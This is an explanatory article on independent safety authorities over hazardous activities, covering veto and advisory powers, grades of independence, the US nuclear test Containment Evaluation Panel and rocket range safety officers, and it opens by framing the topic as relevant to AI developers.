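# Independent safety authority over hazardous tests and releases, from rocket ranges to AI developers

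## What a separate safety authority is and what makes it independent

A separate safety authority is a person or body that has formal power over the safety of a dangerous activity and does not answer to the people carrying it out. Governments and companies have used such authorities for rocket launches, nuclear weapons tests, submarines and airliners. In 2026, the companies that train the most capable AI models also face the question of whether to have one, because somebody has to decide whether a new system is safe enough to train, test or release.

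In the last minutes of a rocket countdown, a controller polls the stations in turn, and the engineers responsible for the engines, the guidance and the payload each answer "go". One station belongs to a safety officer from outside the launch team, who has been checking whether any boat has strayed into the area where debris could fall and whether the tracking systems work. If that officer answers "no-go", the rocket stays on the pad, without the officer having to persuade anyone. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) take this poll as a model for AI companies because a single refusal holds the launch.

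At NASA's Wallops Flight Facility in Virginia, the NASA projects, other agencies and private companies that bring rockets to the site are called "range users". NASA's *Wallops Flight Facility Range Safety Manual* (2019) requires them to follow rules that protect the public, the workforce and property. The site has its own Safety Office, and a Range Safety Chief Engineer holds what NASA calls technical authority, meaning ownership of the technical requirements.

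### The operator, the authority and five powers

The test operator is the team or organisation that plans and runs a hazardous test, or decides to release a product. Its superiors, customers or investors judge it on whether the test or release happens. The safety authority is the person or body with formal power over the safety of the test or release. It is separate when it does not answer to the operator. Most operators employ many full-time safety staff, but those staff report to someone who needs the test to happen.

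An authority can hold up to five powers, and the Wallops manual touches on all of them. The first is setting the rules, such as the limit on how much risk a flight may pose to the public. The second is giving permission to start. At Wallops, a flight must first meet a list of "commit criteria." The third is stopping a test in progress, which some rockets allow by carrying a system that ends the flight on command. The fourth is granting waivers, which formally permit a test to proceed without meeting a safety requirement. The fifth is inspecting before the event or investigating after it. This requires a right to information, so range users must deliver design and flight data on a schedule that lets Wallops do its own safety analysis.

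Few bodies hold all five powers, and one power can be of little use without another. An authority that must approve every start has little control if the operator can waive the requirements for approval. Under the Wallops manual, when Wallops manages a launch from another range and the host waives a requirement that both sites share, NASA must still meet its own version of the requirement or go through its own waiver process. Otherwise, a project could avoid the requirement by choosing a lenient host.

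Each power can take the form of a veto or of advice. A veto blocks a test until the body that issued the veto withdraws it or a named superior deliberately overrules it. If the body can only advise, managers can go ahead with the test by ignoring the advice.

A safety authority can be independent without having a veto. In the chemical and process industries, outside assessors may examine a plant's whole emergency shutdown system. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), they finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, which is only advice. Conversely, a manager in the operator's own chain of command may have full authority to stop a test but no independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or recommending as control, and they treat a stop power that nobody has ever used or tested as only a claim. Requiring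 use or testing is strict, since a veto can change what operators propose even if nobody uses it, but it guards against powers that exist only on an organisation chart.

### Why separate the two

Suppose a test is worth $1 million to its operator and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. The operator would bear 2% of the harm, or $100 million, and neighbours, customers and taxpayers would bear the rest. The operator's expected loss is only $0.1 million, so the test looks well worth running to the operator. The expected loss for everyone combined is $5 million, so after counting the $1 million gain, the test loses $4 million on average.

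The operator gains by proceeding whenever B > s × p × H, where B is the benefit, p is the probability of an accident, H is the harm it would cause and s is the operator's share of that harm. The test is worthwhile overall only when B > p × H. With these numbers, the operator will accept any accident risk below 1 in 100, but the acceptable risk overall is below 1 in 5,000. When the risk is between those two figures, even an honest and well-informed operator will run tests that are expected to do more harm than good.

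One answer is to make the operator pay a larger share. In this example, its share would have to rise from 2% to 20%, or $1 billion, before it declined the test. Courts and legislators can raise the share the operator owes, but a company with $100 million in assets cannot pay more than that, and the 2% may simply be the point at which it goes bankrupt.

Liability also does not correct an operator's mistaken estimate of the probability of harm. David Woods (2006), in *How to Design a Safety Organization*, describes how such mistakes arise. People under pressure to deliver make small decisions that each reduce the safety margin slightly, and the evidence of this is scattered across departments, so nobody sees all of it. If the operator in the example believes that the risk is 1 in 100,000, it will expect a loss of $50,000 even when it has to pay for all of the harm, and it will still go ahead,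 so someone else has to estimate the risk as well.

A separate authority's incentives are distorted in the opposite direction, toward refusing too much. Take a safer test, again worth $1 million, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $50,000, so the test has an expected net benefit of $950,000. But an authority that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for progress has nothing to gain by approving it. Refusing a hundred such tests would lose $95 million, and nobody would open an inquiry into the refusals. The loss is larger when the work also benefits outsiders, as a weather satellite does.

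Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging decisions by whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than by the outcome. That protects an authority that reasonably approves a test or release that then goes badly, but it gives the authority no positive reason to approve one. This is one argument for letting a named superior, who is responsible for progress as well as safety, overrule a veto. The risk is that the superior will have the same incentives as the operator.

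Some engineers object to a separate safety authority because they believe safety is the responsibility of the people doing the work. At a 2003 public meeting, according to a transcript on the Department of Energy's website, one speaker insisted that safety is the responsibility of the "line", the chain of command that runs the project, from top to bottom. The speaker contrasted this with a proposal that NASA create an organisation "off to the side" to handle waivers. The objection has some merit, because an operator that expects an inspector to catch its mistakes may look less hard for them. But feeling responsible does not change who bears the losses from an accident, and an operator can remain responsible for safety while an outside body checks its work. In the process industries, for example, the plant's owner keeps the legal duty of care and must also arrange for an outside assessment.

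### How engineers grade independence

Software engineers have the most developed vocabulary for independent checking. They use "independent verification and validation" to mean that people other than the developers check that a program matches its specification and does what its users need. The governing standard is IEEE 1012 (latest edition, IEEE 2025). According to the training company Tonex, IEEE's definition requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA's software handbook uses the same three terms.

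National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, spells out what each one requires.

- **Technical independence** means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or at least test the shared ones.
- **Managerial independence** means that they belong to an organisation outside the contractor and the programme. They choose what to examine, by which methods and when, and they decide which problems to pursue.
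- **Financial independence** means that somebody outside the programme controls their budget, so that the programme cannot divert the money or threaten to.

In the worked example, technical independence provides the second estimate of the probability, managerial independence keeps the operator's interest in approval from influencing the checkers, and financial independence protects their funding if they refuse. An office can easily have one kind of independence without another. At the time of the study, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. It was not financially independent, because part of its money for this work came from that programme. Staffing also matters. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that after the loss of the shuttle Columbia that year, the chief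 investigator called NASA's safety organisation "on paper, perfect" but said it had too few people to have influence.

The National Academies study sorts real arrangements into four grades. In the "classical" form the checkers have all three kinds of independence. For the Trident submarine programme, one Navy laboratory wrote the software and a second, separate laboratory checked it. In the "modified" form, developer and checker are different companies, but the same office directs and pays both. The "internal" form keeps the checkers inside the developing company under a different level of management, where they share its culture and feel its need for profit. In the "embedded" form they report to the same managers as the developers, and their independence rests on personal integrity alone. (AI companies use "embedded evaluator" for something else, an outsider who works inside the company.)

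More distance between checkers and developers is not always better. The US Air Force told the study's committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that their presence alone made developers more careful. It had also found that the further the checkers were from daily work, the later their findings reached the developers. Findings are harder to act on when they arrive after the design is settled. The Air Force was describing its own experience and gave no figures, but the explanation is plausible.

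Because separation is costly, organisations reserve the stronger grades for the larger dangers. NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule in the software handbook, requires independent verification for the agency's top category of projects, and for the second category when the payload is in one of the two highest risk classes. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, bases the grade on the number of people who could die. The table below follows the draft text by IEC (1997). The right-hand column applies when the design is new or complex, or when the company has little experience with similar designs.

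| Worst likely consequence | Minimum assessor, familiar design | Minimum assessor, novel or complex design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

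The 2010 edition applies the same steps to the safety systems themselves, and the step depends on how reliable each system has to be, as the table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows. A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and is to add further requirements on independence.

The draft's requirements are weaker than the labels in the table suggest. The levels are only "highly recommended", and a company may choose a lower one if it writes down why. An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company if its management and resources are separate from those of the main development. The assessors have a strong right of access to everyone involved and to all relevant information, but the managers responsible for safety on the project must approve the assessment plan, including its scope, alongside them.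 By the National Academies' definition, this is a gap in managerial independence, because the people being assessed have a say in what the assessors examine.

### Independent, involved, informed, informative

Drawing on the failures at NASA, Woods, who studies organisational accidents at Ohio State University, told a Senate hearing in October 2003 that an effective safety organisation has to be independent, involved and informed. In the printed record, *The Future of NASA* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2016), Woods calls these properties "mutually reinforcing". But in the later book chapter, Woods adds a fourth requirement, that the organisation be informative, and writes that the four "are in conflict".

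For Woods, a safety organisation is independent when it can challenge senior management's assumptions about risk. At NASA this would have required funding directly from Congress, and leaders who answered to people Congress chose rather than to the agency's head. The organisation is involved when it takes part in everyday decisions, such as by owning technical standards, granting waivers, sitting in readiness reviews and defining what counts as an anomaly. It is informed when it actively finds out how people actually do the work, rather than how the procedures describe it. It is informative when it uses that knowledge to show managers where they have misjudged the danger and where money would help most.

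The first two conditions conflict because the same contact that produces knowledge also produces loyalty. An engineer who has sat in a project's daily meetings for two years knows which valve sticks and which test result everybody distrusts. But the engineer has also agreed to dozens of earlier decisions, and will find it awkward to call the next one unsafe when it follows from them. Moving the engineer to another building weakens the loyalty, but the knowledge is out of date within months. The National Academies study found the same tradeoff among software checkers, where teams close to the developers learn faster and cost less but are more likely to approve a faulty group decision without noticing.

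Woods uses the phrase "cold water and an empty gun" for safety staff who get this wrong. They raise doubts that threaten the schedule, but when project managers ask how to fix the problem within the time and money available, they have nothing to offer. Managers then make decisions without them and leave them to compile statistics. Everyone listens to the safety staff right after an accident, but the memory fades while the pressure to deliver continues. Woods would therefore give the safety organisation a substantial budget to spend on helping with the operator's problems, for instance by training people to handle anomalies. Financial independence then also helps the safety organisation stay involved, since managers find it harder to exclude an office that brings money and expertise.

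Woods proposed these conditions in reply to congressional staff who asked how to design such an office. The proposal draws on accident investigations and research on how people revise mistaken judgements, but Woods did not compare organisations that met the conditions with organisations that did not. The conditions still help in examining the five powers, because the powers require different degrees of involvement. An authority can write rules or audit records from a distance, but deciding on waivers and launch readiness brings it into the operator's daily work, where the conflict between knowing enough and staying independent is sharpest.

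## Permission to start: review of American nuclear weapons tests

A nuclear device releases its energy within about a millionth of a second, so nobody can stop a test that starts to go wrong. A safety authority has to act beforehand, by refusing permission or attaching conditions. The United States tested nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1992, and during that time the laboratories that designed the weapons lost part of their control over the decision to test them.

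### Advisers inside the task force

Operation Crossroads, the first test series after the Second World War, consisted of two explosions at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in the summer of 1946. Joint Task Force One, under Vice Admiral William Blandy, ran the series. Stafford Warren, a doctor who had overseen radiation safety for the wartime bomb project, led the task force's radiological safety section and answered to Blandy. Warren could warn that a ship was too radioactive to work on, but Blandy could overrule him. After the second explosion drenched the target ships with radioactive water, sailors spent days trying to scrub them clean while Warren argued that the work was too dangerous. Blandy stopped the cleaning on August 10, after Warren produced evidence of plutonium, which the sailors' instruments could not detect.

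Safety advisers had no more power at Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on March 1, 1954. Major General Percy Clarkson commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, directed its scientific work. The night before the test, their forecasters told them that the winds had become less favourable. The forecasters had no authority to postpone the test, and Clarkson and Graves kept to the schedule.

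According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for Congress, the designers expected a yield of about 6,000 kilotons and got 15,000. The fallout covered a larger area and drifted further east than they had expected. It gave 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness and overexposed the inhabitants of two islands about 100 miles away. A separate authority might have refused permission to fire in doubtful winds, but it would have needed its own weapons physicists to catch the error in the yield estimate.

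### From Eagle to Baneberry

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. It also banned underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, so a serious leak became a diplomatic problem as well as a health hazard. Most American tests took place at the Nevada Test Site, where two competing laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, buried and fired their own devices.

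That summer Robert Brownlee, who worked on containment at Los Alamos, became convinced that a coming Livermore test called Eagle would leak. A pipe ran up from the device so that instruments could view the explosion, and Brownlee saw no way for the pipe to close in time. He told Graves, who called Livermore's director, and the two laboratories met in Las Vegas to discuss the design. Livermore fired Eagle in December, and it leaked. Brownlee tells the story in *Caging the Dragon* (1995), the Defense Nuclear Agency's book of interviews with people who worked on containment. His account comes from one side of an old rivalry, and he also thinks that Livermore's crew stacked some lead rings wrongly in the pipe, which Livermore's staff denied. But a competent outsider had predicted the leak months earlier, and Livermore did not need anyone else's agreement to go ahead with the test.

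The government set up a Test Evaluation Panel at about this time to review the tests. A former Livermore employee told the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that the panel was mainly administrative, and that the laboratories' representatives were people who ran the tests, such as test group directors, rather than containment specialists.

On December 18, 1970, a Livermore test called Baneberry broke through to the surface about three and a half minutes after detonation. It released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity (a curie is the radioactivity of about one gram of radium), contaminated some workers and buildings, and sent up material that monitors tracked as far as the Canadian border. Experts never fully agreed on the cause. Normally the shock of an underground explosion compresses the surrounding rock, which then springs back and squeezes the cracks shut. Baneberry's crew had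 placed the device in clay saturated with water, which was probably too weak to do this. A buried face of hard rock may also have reflected the explosion's force back, and a nearby fault gave the gas a path upward.

The drillers had a lot of trouble with the hole. Hudson, a specialist quoted by the Defense Nuclear Agency, recalled that some people had unanswered questions before the shot but no real reason to believe it would vent. Hudson doubted that anyone then understood containment well enough to have avoided the accident, even with the answers.

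The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, suspended testing for about six months. It gave the old panel new members with wider knowledge of geology and groundwater, and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel. The panel first met under its new name in March 1971, before testing resumed.

### How a Nevada test got permission

By the late 1980s, the laboratory sponsoring a test first chose a hole and wrote a plan to fill it above the device with gravel, sand and solid plugs. The US Geological Survey, a federal science agency, checked the site for features that had caused trouble before, including faults, nearby hard rock, weak clay, and carbonate minerals that give off gas when heated.

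Two to three months before the test, the laboratory presented its plan to the panel. Each member put a written judgement on record and chose a category, but the panel did not vote. "A" meant high confidence that the explosion would stay contained, "B" less but still adequate confidence, and "C" some doubt. A member could also declare the plan impossible to categorise. A test counted as successfully contained if normal instruments detected no radioactivity outside the test site and there was no unanticipated release inside it. The panel's guidelines required members to ignore cost, schedule and the purpose of the test. The chairman summarised their views in a recommendation to the manager of the Nevada Operations Office, the local branch of the Department of Energy, which had taken over the testing programme.

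The manager decided whether to ask headquarters for authority to detonate the device. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the request contained the panel's recommendations, an environmental review, a check of treaty compliance and a separate study of dangers such as accidental detonation. The department's Office of Military Application gave the approval. Until then, the laboratory could keep preparing but could not take any irreversible step.

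At the site, the laboratory then needed permission from an official called the Test Controller to move the device, lower it into the hole and bury it. Four people advised the Test Controller. A senior scientist from the sponsoring laboratory chaired the group, and the others were a radiation monitoring expert from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a meteorologist from the weather service and a doctor trained in radiation medicine. They met about a week before the test, several times the day before, and again on the day itself. At one of the meetings, the laboratory had to show whether its crew had filled the hole according to the plan. On the morning of the test, the chairman recommended going ahead or waiting, but the Test Controller alone decided whether to arm and fire the device.

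Written limits determined whether the weather allowed a test to go ahead. For each test, forecasters assumed that the explosion would vent suddenly and mapped where the fallout would land. The EPA judged that it could shelter or evacuate people within about 125 miles of the control point. The test had to wait if the forecast showed that people further away could receive more than 0.17 roentgens in a year, at least eight times the exposure from a chest X-ray. Within that distance, the limit was 0.5 roentgens, and monitors had to be ready downwind.

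The forecasts relied on a single accident in 1964, but the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a release ten times larger would only roughly double the distance at which doses reached the limits. Weather delayed about a third of all tests, in one case for 16 days. Clarkson and Graves had no such rule at Castle Bravo.

### How separate the panel was

The panel had a chairman and up to 11 members. The Nevada manager appointed the chairman. Six institutions nominated one member each, subject to the chairman's agreement and the manager's approval. They were the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia; the Defense Nuclear Agency, which sponsored tests of its own; the Geological Survey; and Nevada's Desert Research Institute. Another three to five members joined for their expertise. James Carothers, who chaired the panel from its first meeting, had previously run Livermore's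 test programme.

The panel was therefore separate from the laboratory whose test it was judging, but much less separate from the testing programme as a whole. It advised a manager whose office planned the tests with the laboratories, and the manager could legally request authority to detonate the device regardless of the panel's advice.

By 1989, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the manager had never sent headquarters a request that even one member had rated "C", though a joint American and British test in 1984 went ahead with an "unable to categorize". A single "C" was therefore close to a veto, probably because the members' statements went to headquarters with the request. A manager who overruled a "C" would have had to defend the decision to headquarters, and to everyone else if the test leaked.

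Telling the panel to disregard the benefits of a test could have made it reject too many tests, but the manager and headquarters could weigh those benefits themselves. In November 1971 they approved a test called Diagonal Line because they judged its objectives worth the risk. The panel had thought that the carbonate rock there would probably let gas seep out hours or days after the explosion, but it expected too little to detect beyond the boundary. Monitors outside the boundary did detect the gas, and nobody fired a test in that part of the test site again.

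### Releases before and after Baneberry

The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for underground tests. It includes only major releases up to 1970 but all known releases from 1971 to 1988.

| Source of release | Curies |
| --- | --- |
| Three tests in 1962 (Des Moines, Eel and Platte) | 14,800,000 |
| 26 other tests, 1958–1970 | 3,800,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| Containment failures and late seeps, 1971–1988 | 11,500 |
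| Deliberate and operational releases, 1971–1988 | 42,500 |

The total radioactivity released fell from about 25 million curies to 54,000. Most of the later figure came from one tunnel, which staff deliberately ventilated after a 1986 test called Mighty Oak. Someone who had stood at the worst point on the site's boundary for every test after Baneberry would have received about a thousandth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

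The drop exaggerates the effect of the 1971 reforms. More than half of the earlier total came from the three 1962 tests, when the United States was still exploding bombs in the open air and had less reason to care about leaks from underground tests. But even without those three and Baneberry, the remaining 26 tests released over 300 times as much as all the unintended leaks of the next 18 years.

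### How much credit the panel deserves

Better engineering explains much of the improvement, and some of that engineering came well before the panel. Designers at first buried a device of Y kilotons at a depth of 300 × Y^(1/3) feet. The first test at exactly that depth, in October 1958, leaked, and they promptly added a few hundred feet. By 1989 the rule was roughly 400 × Y^(1/3) feet, with a minimum of 600, so an 8-kiloton device was buried at 800 feet instead of the 600 feet under the original formula.

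Testers also learned from Scroll, a 1968 test whose crew had put the only plug where the ground later collapsed. The loose filling drained away and left an open hole to the surface. A typical Livermore hole in the 1980s had six plugs, and in about half of all drill-hole tests the radiation did not get past the lowest plug. After Baneberry, site selectors avoided places with a lot of saturated clay.

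In its early years the panel had to judge mostly by experience, and computer modelling helped only later. The first calculations after Baneberry treated the ground as varying in only one dimension and wrongly showed the rock squeezing shut around the explosion. Years passed before a two-dimensional model that included the clay, the fault and the hard rock reproduced the failure.

The panel's members also could not pick out the tests that would leak. Of more than 200 tests after Baneberry, four failed by the panel's definition, and two of those leaks were detectable outside the site. Most or all of the members had given each of the four the top category. The panel put no number on "high confidence", but the failure rate was a little under 1 in 50. Members also gave nine "A"s to a 1984 test called Midas Myth, which released nothing into the air but opened an unexpected crater that injured several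 people, one of whom later died. No one can count the leaks the panel prevented, because no plan with a "C" went forward.

The two laboratories' records also suggest that engineering mattered more than the panel's review. The same panel reviewed both laboratories' tests, but according to Brownlee, Los Alamos did not have even a seep after Baneberry, while Livermore had two incidents. Los Alamos kept using the same filling plan, which its engineers saw no reason to improve. With so few failures, though, the difference could be luck.

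There is better evidence that the panel changed how people behaved. Scolman, a former test director, told Carothers that getting a test through the old panel had never been a particular problem, but that "one worried mightily about getting shots through the CEP", the new panel.

The panel could also step in late. In a test called Galena, readings from the hole suggested that the filling might have a gap of about 30 feet. The test director was satisfied that there was no gap but could not prove it. Los Alamos staff asked for a formal review, which halted the test until the panel could meet. Members assumed that the gap was real, decided that the explosion would stay underground anyway, and let the test go ahead. It did not leak. Before Baneberry, a rival laboratory's doubts about the Eagle test had led only to an argument between the laboratories.

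Engineers and geologists therefore deserve most of the credit for the cleaner record. The panel most likely contributed by keeping laboratories from ignoring their findings when time was short.

### The laboratories judging themselves

Critics can object that the laboratories were still judging themselves. Almost nobody outside the weapons programme had tried to contain a nuclear explosion, so the panel had to draw on the laboratories' own experts, and outsiders had little means of checking them.

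The Office of Technology Assessment replied that the charter made the panel independent and kept cost and schedule out of its judgements, that each member answered for a separate written opinion, and that no manager had ever tried to get a plan rated "C" approved. The argument from the charter is weak, since a charter cannot stop members from sharing their employers' assumptions. The lack of "C"s could mean that the laboratories fixed doubtful plans in advance, or that members rarely gave a "C". The panel is on record as refusing at least one plan, the first site for a 1980 test called Riola. Livermore moved the test to a new site, which members gave eight "A"s, but the test leaked there.

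A later observation by outsiders supports the reply better. In April 1994, after American testing had ended, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal watchdog, watched the panel practise on an imaginary Livermore test. The proposal was to bury the device only about 46 metres down, although the panel had recently considered a Los Alamos plan to bury a device of similar yield at more than 60 metres. About half the members marked the Livermore proposal down. Members also raised, without prompting, every technical problem that the board's staff had noticed. John Conway, the board's chairman, sent the findings to the Department of Energy and called the review "comprehensive, independent, and technically-based" (Conway (1994)). However, no real test depended on the outcome of the exercise.

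Competition between Los Alamos and Livermore probably contributed as much to the review's independence as the charter did. Each laboratory had a member who understood the other's work and had no stake in the particular test the other was proposing. But both laboratories needed testing to continue, so they had reason not to set a standard that would be too hard for them to meet.

The panel's dependence on experience was harder to fix. In 1994 about half of its members and consultants were retired, and Carothers was still chairman after 204 meetings. One member said the panel's intuition was "terribly calibrated" for small, shallow explosions, because it came from experience with large, deep ones.

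## Stopping a test in progress: range safety at rocket launches

Unlike a nuclear test, a rocket launch lasts several minutes, and for much of that time someone can stop it. At American launch sites, that person has traditionally been a government officer who watches the flight from the ground and can destroy the rocket even if its owner objects. The Space Force calls this person the mission flight control officer, and NASA calls them the range safety officer.

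On July 22, 1962, the rocket carrying Mariner 1, a NASA probe bound for Venus, veered off course after leaving Cape Canaveral in Florida. The range safety officer destroyed it 293 seconds after launch, six seconds before its stages would have separated and the destruct command would have stopped working.

### Whom the officer answers to

The Space Force runs two large ranges, one at Cape Canaveral and one at Vandenberg in California, each operated by a unit called a Space Launch Delta. Under Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022), the delta's commander has overall authority for public safety. The commander's Chief of Safety works with the launch company to develop the criteria for ending a flight. The officers who apply those criteria come from a different branch of the delta, under the Vice Commander for Operations. None of these people reports to the launch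 company.

The arrangement is less independent in other ways. The range is not financially independent, because launch companies pay the full cost of the safety work on their launches, although they are obliged to do so. The commander is also responsible for running the range, and can accept extra risk on a government launch that the country needs. The commander has less discretion over commercial launches, which also need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a company requests an exemption from an FAA requirement, the FAA and the range review the request together, and neither can overrule the other's refusal.

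NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) gives the range safety officer authority to hold a launch, abort it or end the flight. The officer's organisation reports to a safety authority, not to the project. At Wallops, the Safety Office is responsible for range safety.

Operators can contest safety requirements long before launch day, in a process called tailoring. They and the safety staff go through the requirements one by one and record which apply, and whether the operator will meet each one as written or in another way that is about as safe. If they cannot agree at NASA's Wallops range, the operator takes its case past the Range Safety Chief Engineer to the next higher safety authority, and so on until the dispute is settled. The appeal stays within the safety organisation, so a project manager cannot win the dispute by appealing to the people who most want the launch. At the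 Space Force ranges, tailoring that affects public safety goes to the delta's commander, who also has launches to run, or to a representative.

### From hazard analysis to destruction

Analysts spend months preparing for a decision the officer makes in a few seconds. They list the ways the rocket could fail, estimate how likely each one is, and work out what pieces it would break into and where the wind would carry them. They also estimate how many people live under the flight path and how many of them would be indoors at launch.

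They use this work to draw two sets of lines on a map. The impact limit lines enclose the area where debris may fall. The destruct lines lie inside them, and the officer ends the flight if the rocket's instantaneous impact point, rather than the rocket itself, is going to cross one. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation*, an older edition of its regulations, defines this as the point where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped, ignoring air resistance.

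The impact point moves ahead quickly as the rocket gains speed, so the gap between the destruct lines and the impact limit lines has to allow for the time it takes to act. Suppose the point is moving toward a town at 2 kilometres per second, and the officer and the equipment together need 4 seconds to act. The destruct line then has to be at least 8 kilometres short of the impact limit line, plus a margin for the spread of the debris.

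Space Systems Command requires at least two independent sources of tracking data when an officer controls the flight. One must normally be GPS, and the other can be ground radar. The officer therefore does not have to rely on the navigation computer that steers the rocket, which may itself have failed.

The rules allow the officer to let a malfunctioning rocket keep flying, so that engineers can collect data, until it would endanger the public or nobody can control it any longer. In August 2021 a small rocket built by the company Astra lost an engine as it left the pad in Alaska, slid sideways and then climbed. The safety staff let it fly for about two and a half minutes before shutting down its engines.

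To destroy a rocket, the officer sends a coded radio signal to receivers on board. These set off explosives that cut open the fuel tanks, or the casings of solid-fuel motors. This ends the thrust and disperses the fuel before it reaches the ground. No single fault may block the command or trigger it by accident. The equipment on the rocket and the equipment on the ground should each work at least 99.9% of the time, which makes about 99.8% for the two together.

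Engineers have to show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. If they tested only the whole system, they would need almost 3,000 successes in a row, because a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of passing that many tests. Instead, they use duplicate components and test the parts separately.

### Calculating expected casualties

The limit that the analysts work to is a number of expected casualties, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. For each place where debris could land, they multiply three quantities and then add up the results:

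E = Σ (p × A × D)

Here p is the probability that the rocket fails and its debris lands in that place. A is the casualty area, the area of ground within which the debris would seriously injure anyone present. D is the number of people per square kilometre. The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the current federal rule for commercial launches, limits expected casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. It also limits any one person's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million for members of the public.

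If a rocket has a 2% chance of failing, and its debris would have a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometres and land among 50 people per square kilometre, the expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.001, ten times the limit. If the operator chose a route on which nine out of ten failures dropped the debris into empty sea, the expected number would be 0.0001, exactly at the limit.

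If a termination system works 99.9% of the time, and the debris then always lands where there is nobody, only one rocket failure in 1,000 still endangers people. The expected number of casualties falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, a hundredth of the limit.

But some rockets may break up over people before anyone can act. If that happens in 5% of failures, those failures contribute 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, which is half the limit and about 50 times the contribution from a faulty termination system. Making the system more reliable would barely change the total, so to lower it the operator would have to move the flight path or clear more people from the area.

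In 2000 the Space Force's predecessor, the Air Force, used a limit of 30 casualties per million launches, compared with 100 per million today. The two figures are not fully comparable, because in 2016 the FAA began to require a single total for the risks from debris, toxic gases and blast, which it had previously judged separately.

The public's protection depends partly on who owns the payload, because a delta's commander can waive the limit for reasons of national need if the launch needs no FAA licence. If the risk exceeds 1,000 casualties per million launches, the commander must notify the head of Space Systems Command. Above 10,000 per million, or one casualty per 100 launches, the head must approve the waiver.

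### Destroyed rockets and casualties

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Both boosters kept firing and flew on without guidance until the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds after the breakup. The seven astronauts died, but nothing in the officer's job could have saved them, because the shuttle had posed no threat to the public before it broke up.

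Termination worked less well on the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, on April 20, 2023. The rocket lost several engines after leaving Texas and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. Its onboard safety system set off the explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight. Nobody was hurt, but a rocket that stays in one piece for 40 seconds could cross the gap the destruct lines are supposed to leave. The casualty calculation should count the system as having failed if the explosives go off but don't break up the rocket in time.

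A rocket still produces debris when its safety system successfully destroys it. In January 2025 a Starship broke up in space and scattered pieces over the Turks and Caicos Islands, where they damaged a car. SpaceX found that the safety system had worked as intended.

The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) found that no launch accident in the American space programme had ever killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a launch-site worker. The finding excludes astronauts and accidents on the ground before launch. In China, by contrast, a Long March rocket veered off course seconds after launch in February 1996 and crashed near a village, killing at least six people by the official count.

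The American record is weaker evidence of the officer's usefulness than it seems, because such accidents should be rare anyway. If each of 3,000 launches carried a risk of 30 casualties per million launches, the expected total would be 0.09 casualties. Even at ten times that risk, the chance of no casualties would be about 40%, treating each casualty as a separate accident. The record does show that launches are not hundreds of times more dangerous than analysts calculate. Better evidence for the officer's usefulness comes from individual flights in which powerful rockets flew with nothing to steer them, as Challenger's boosters did.

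### Approving the decision in advance

In February 2017, SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from Florida with an autonomous system in charge of flight termination, a first for that range. A computer on the rocket compares tracking data with the approved limits and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. The decision takes a fraction of a second and requires no ground radar or radio command. The safety authority's work moves to the months before launch, when it approves the limits and checks the hardware and software.

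Letting onboard software decide when to end a flight removes the risk that an officer will hesitate or that a radio signal will not get through, but it also removes the person who might notice a situation nobody had foreseen. A mistake in the rules or the software could affect every rocket that carries the same system, so reviewing them in advance matters more than any single review of an officer's judgement.

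The FAA's current rule, Part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations, has covered all commercial launch and reentry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). An operator that relies on aborting flights to protect the public has to write the rules for doing so and submit the methods, numerical criteria and maps with its licence application. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one method the agency accepts for writing these rules.

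The eCFR text requires the system to end the flight in three situations:

- Valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit.
- The rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the safety system, and might later cross a limit.
- The tracking data have become invalid, and further flight might cross a limit.

The limits also must not trigger a termination that would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket continue. For example, destroying a rocket over a city could be more dangerous than letting it fly past.

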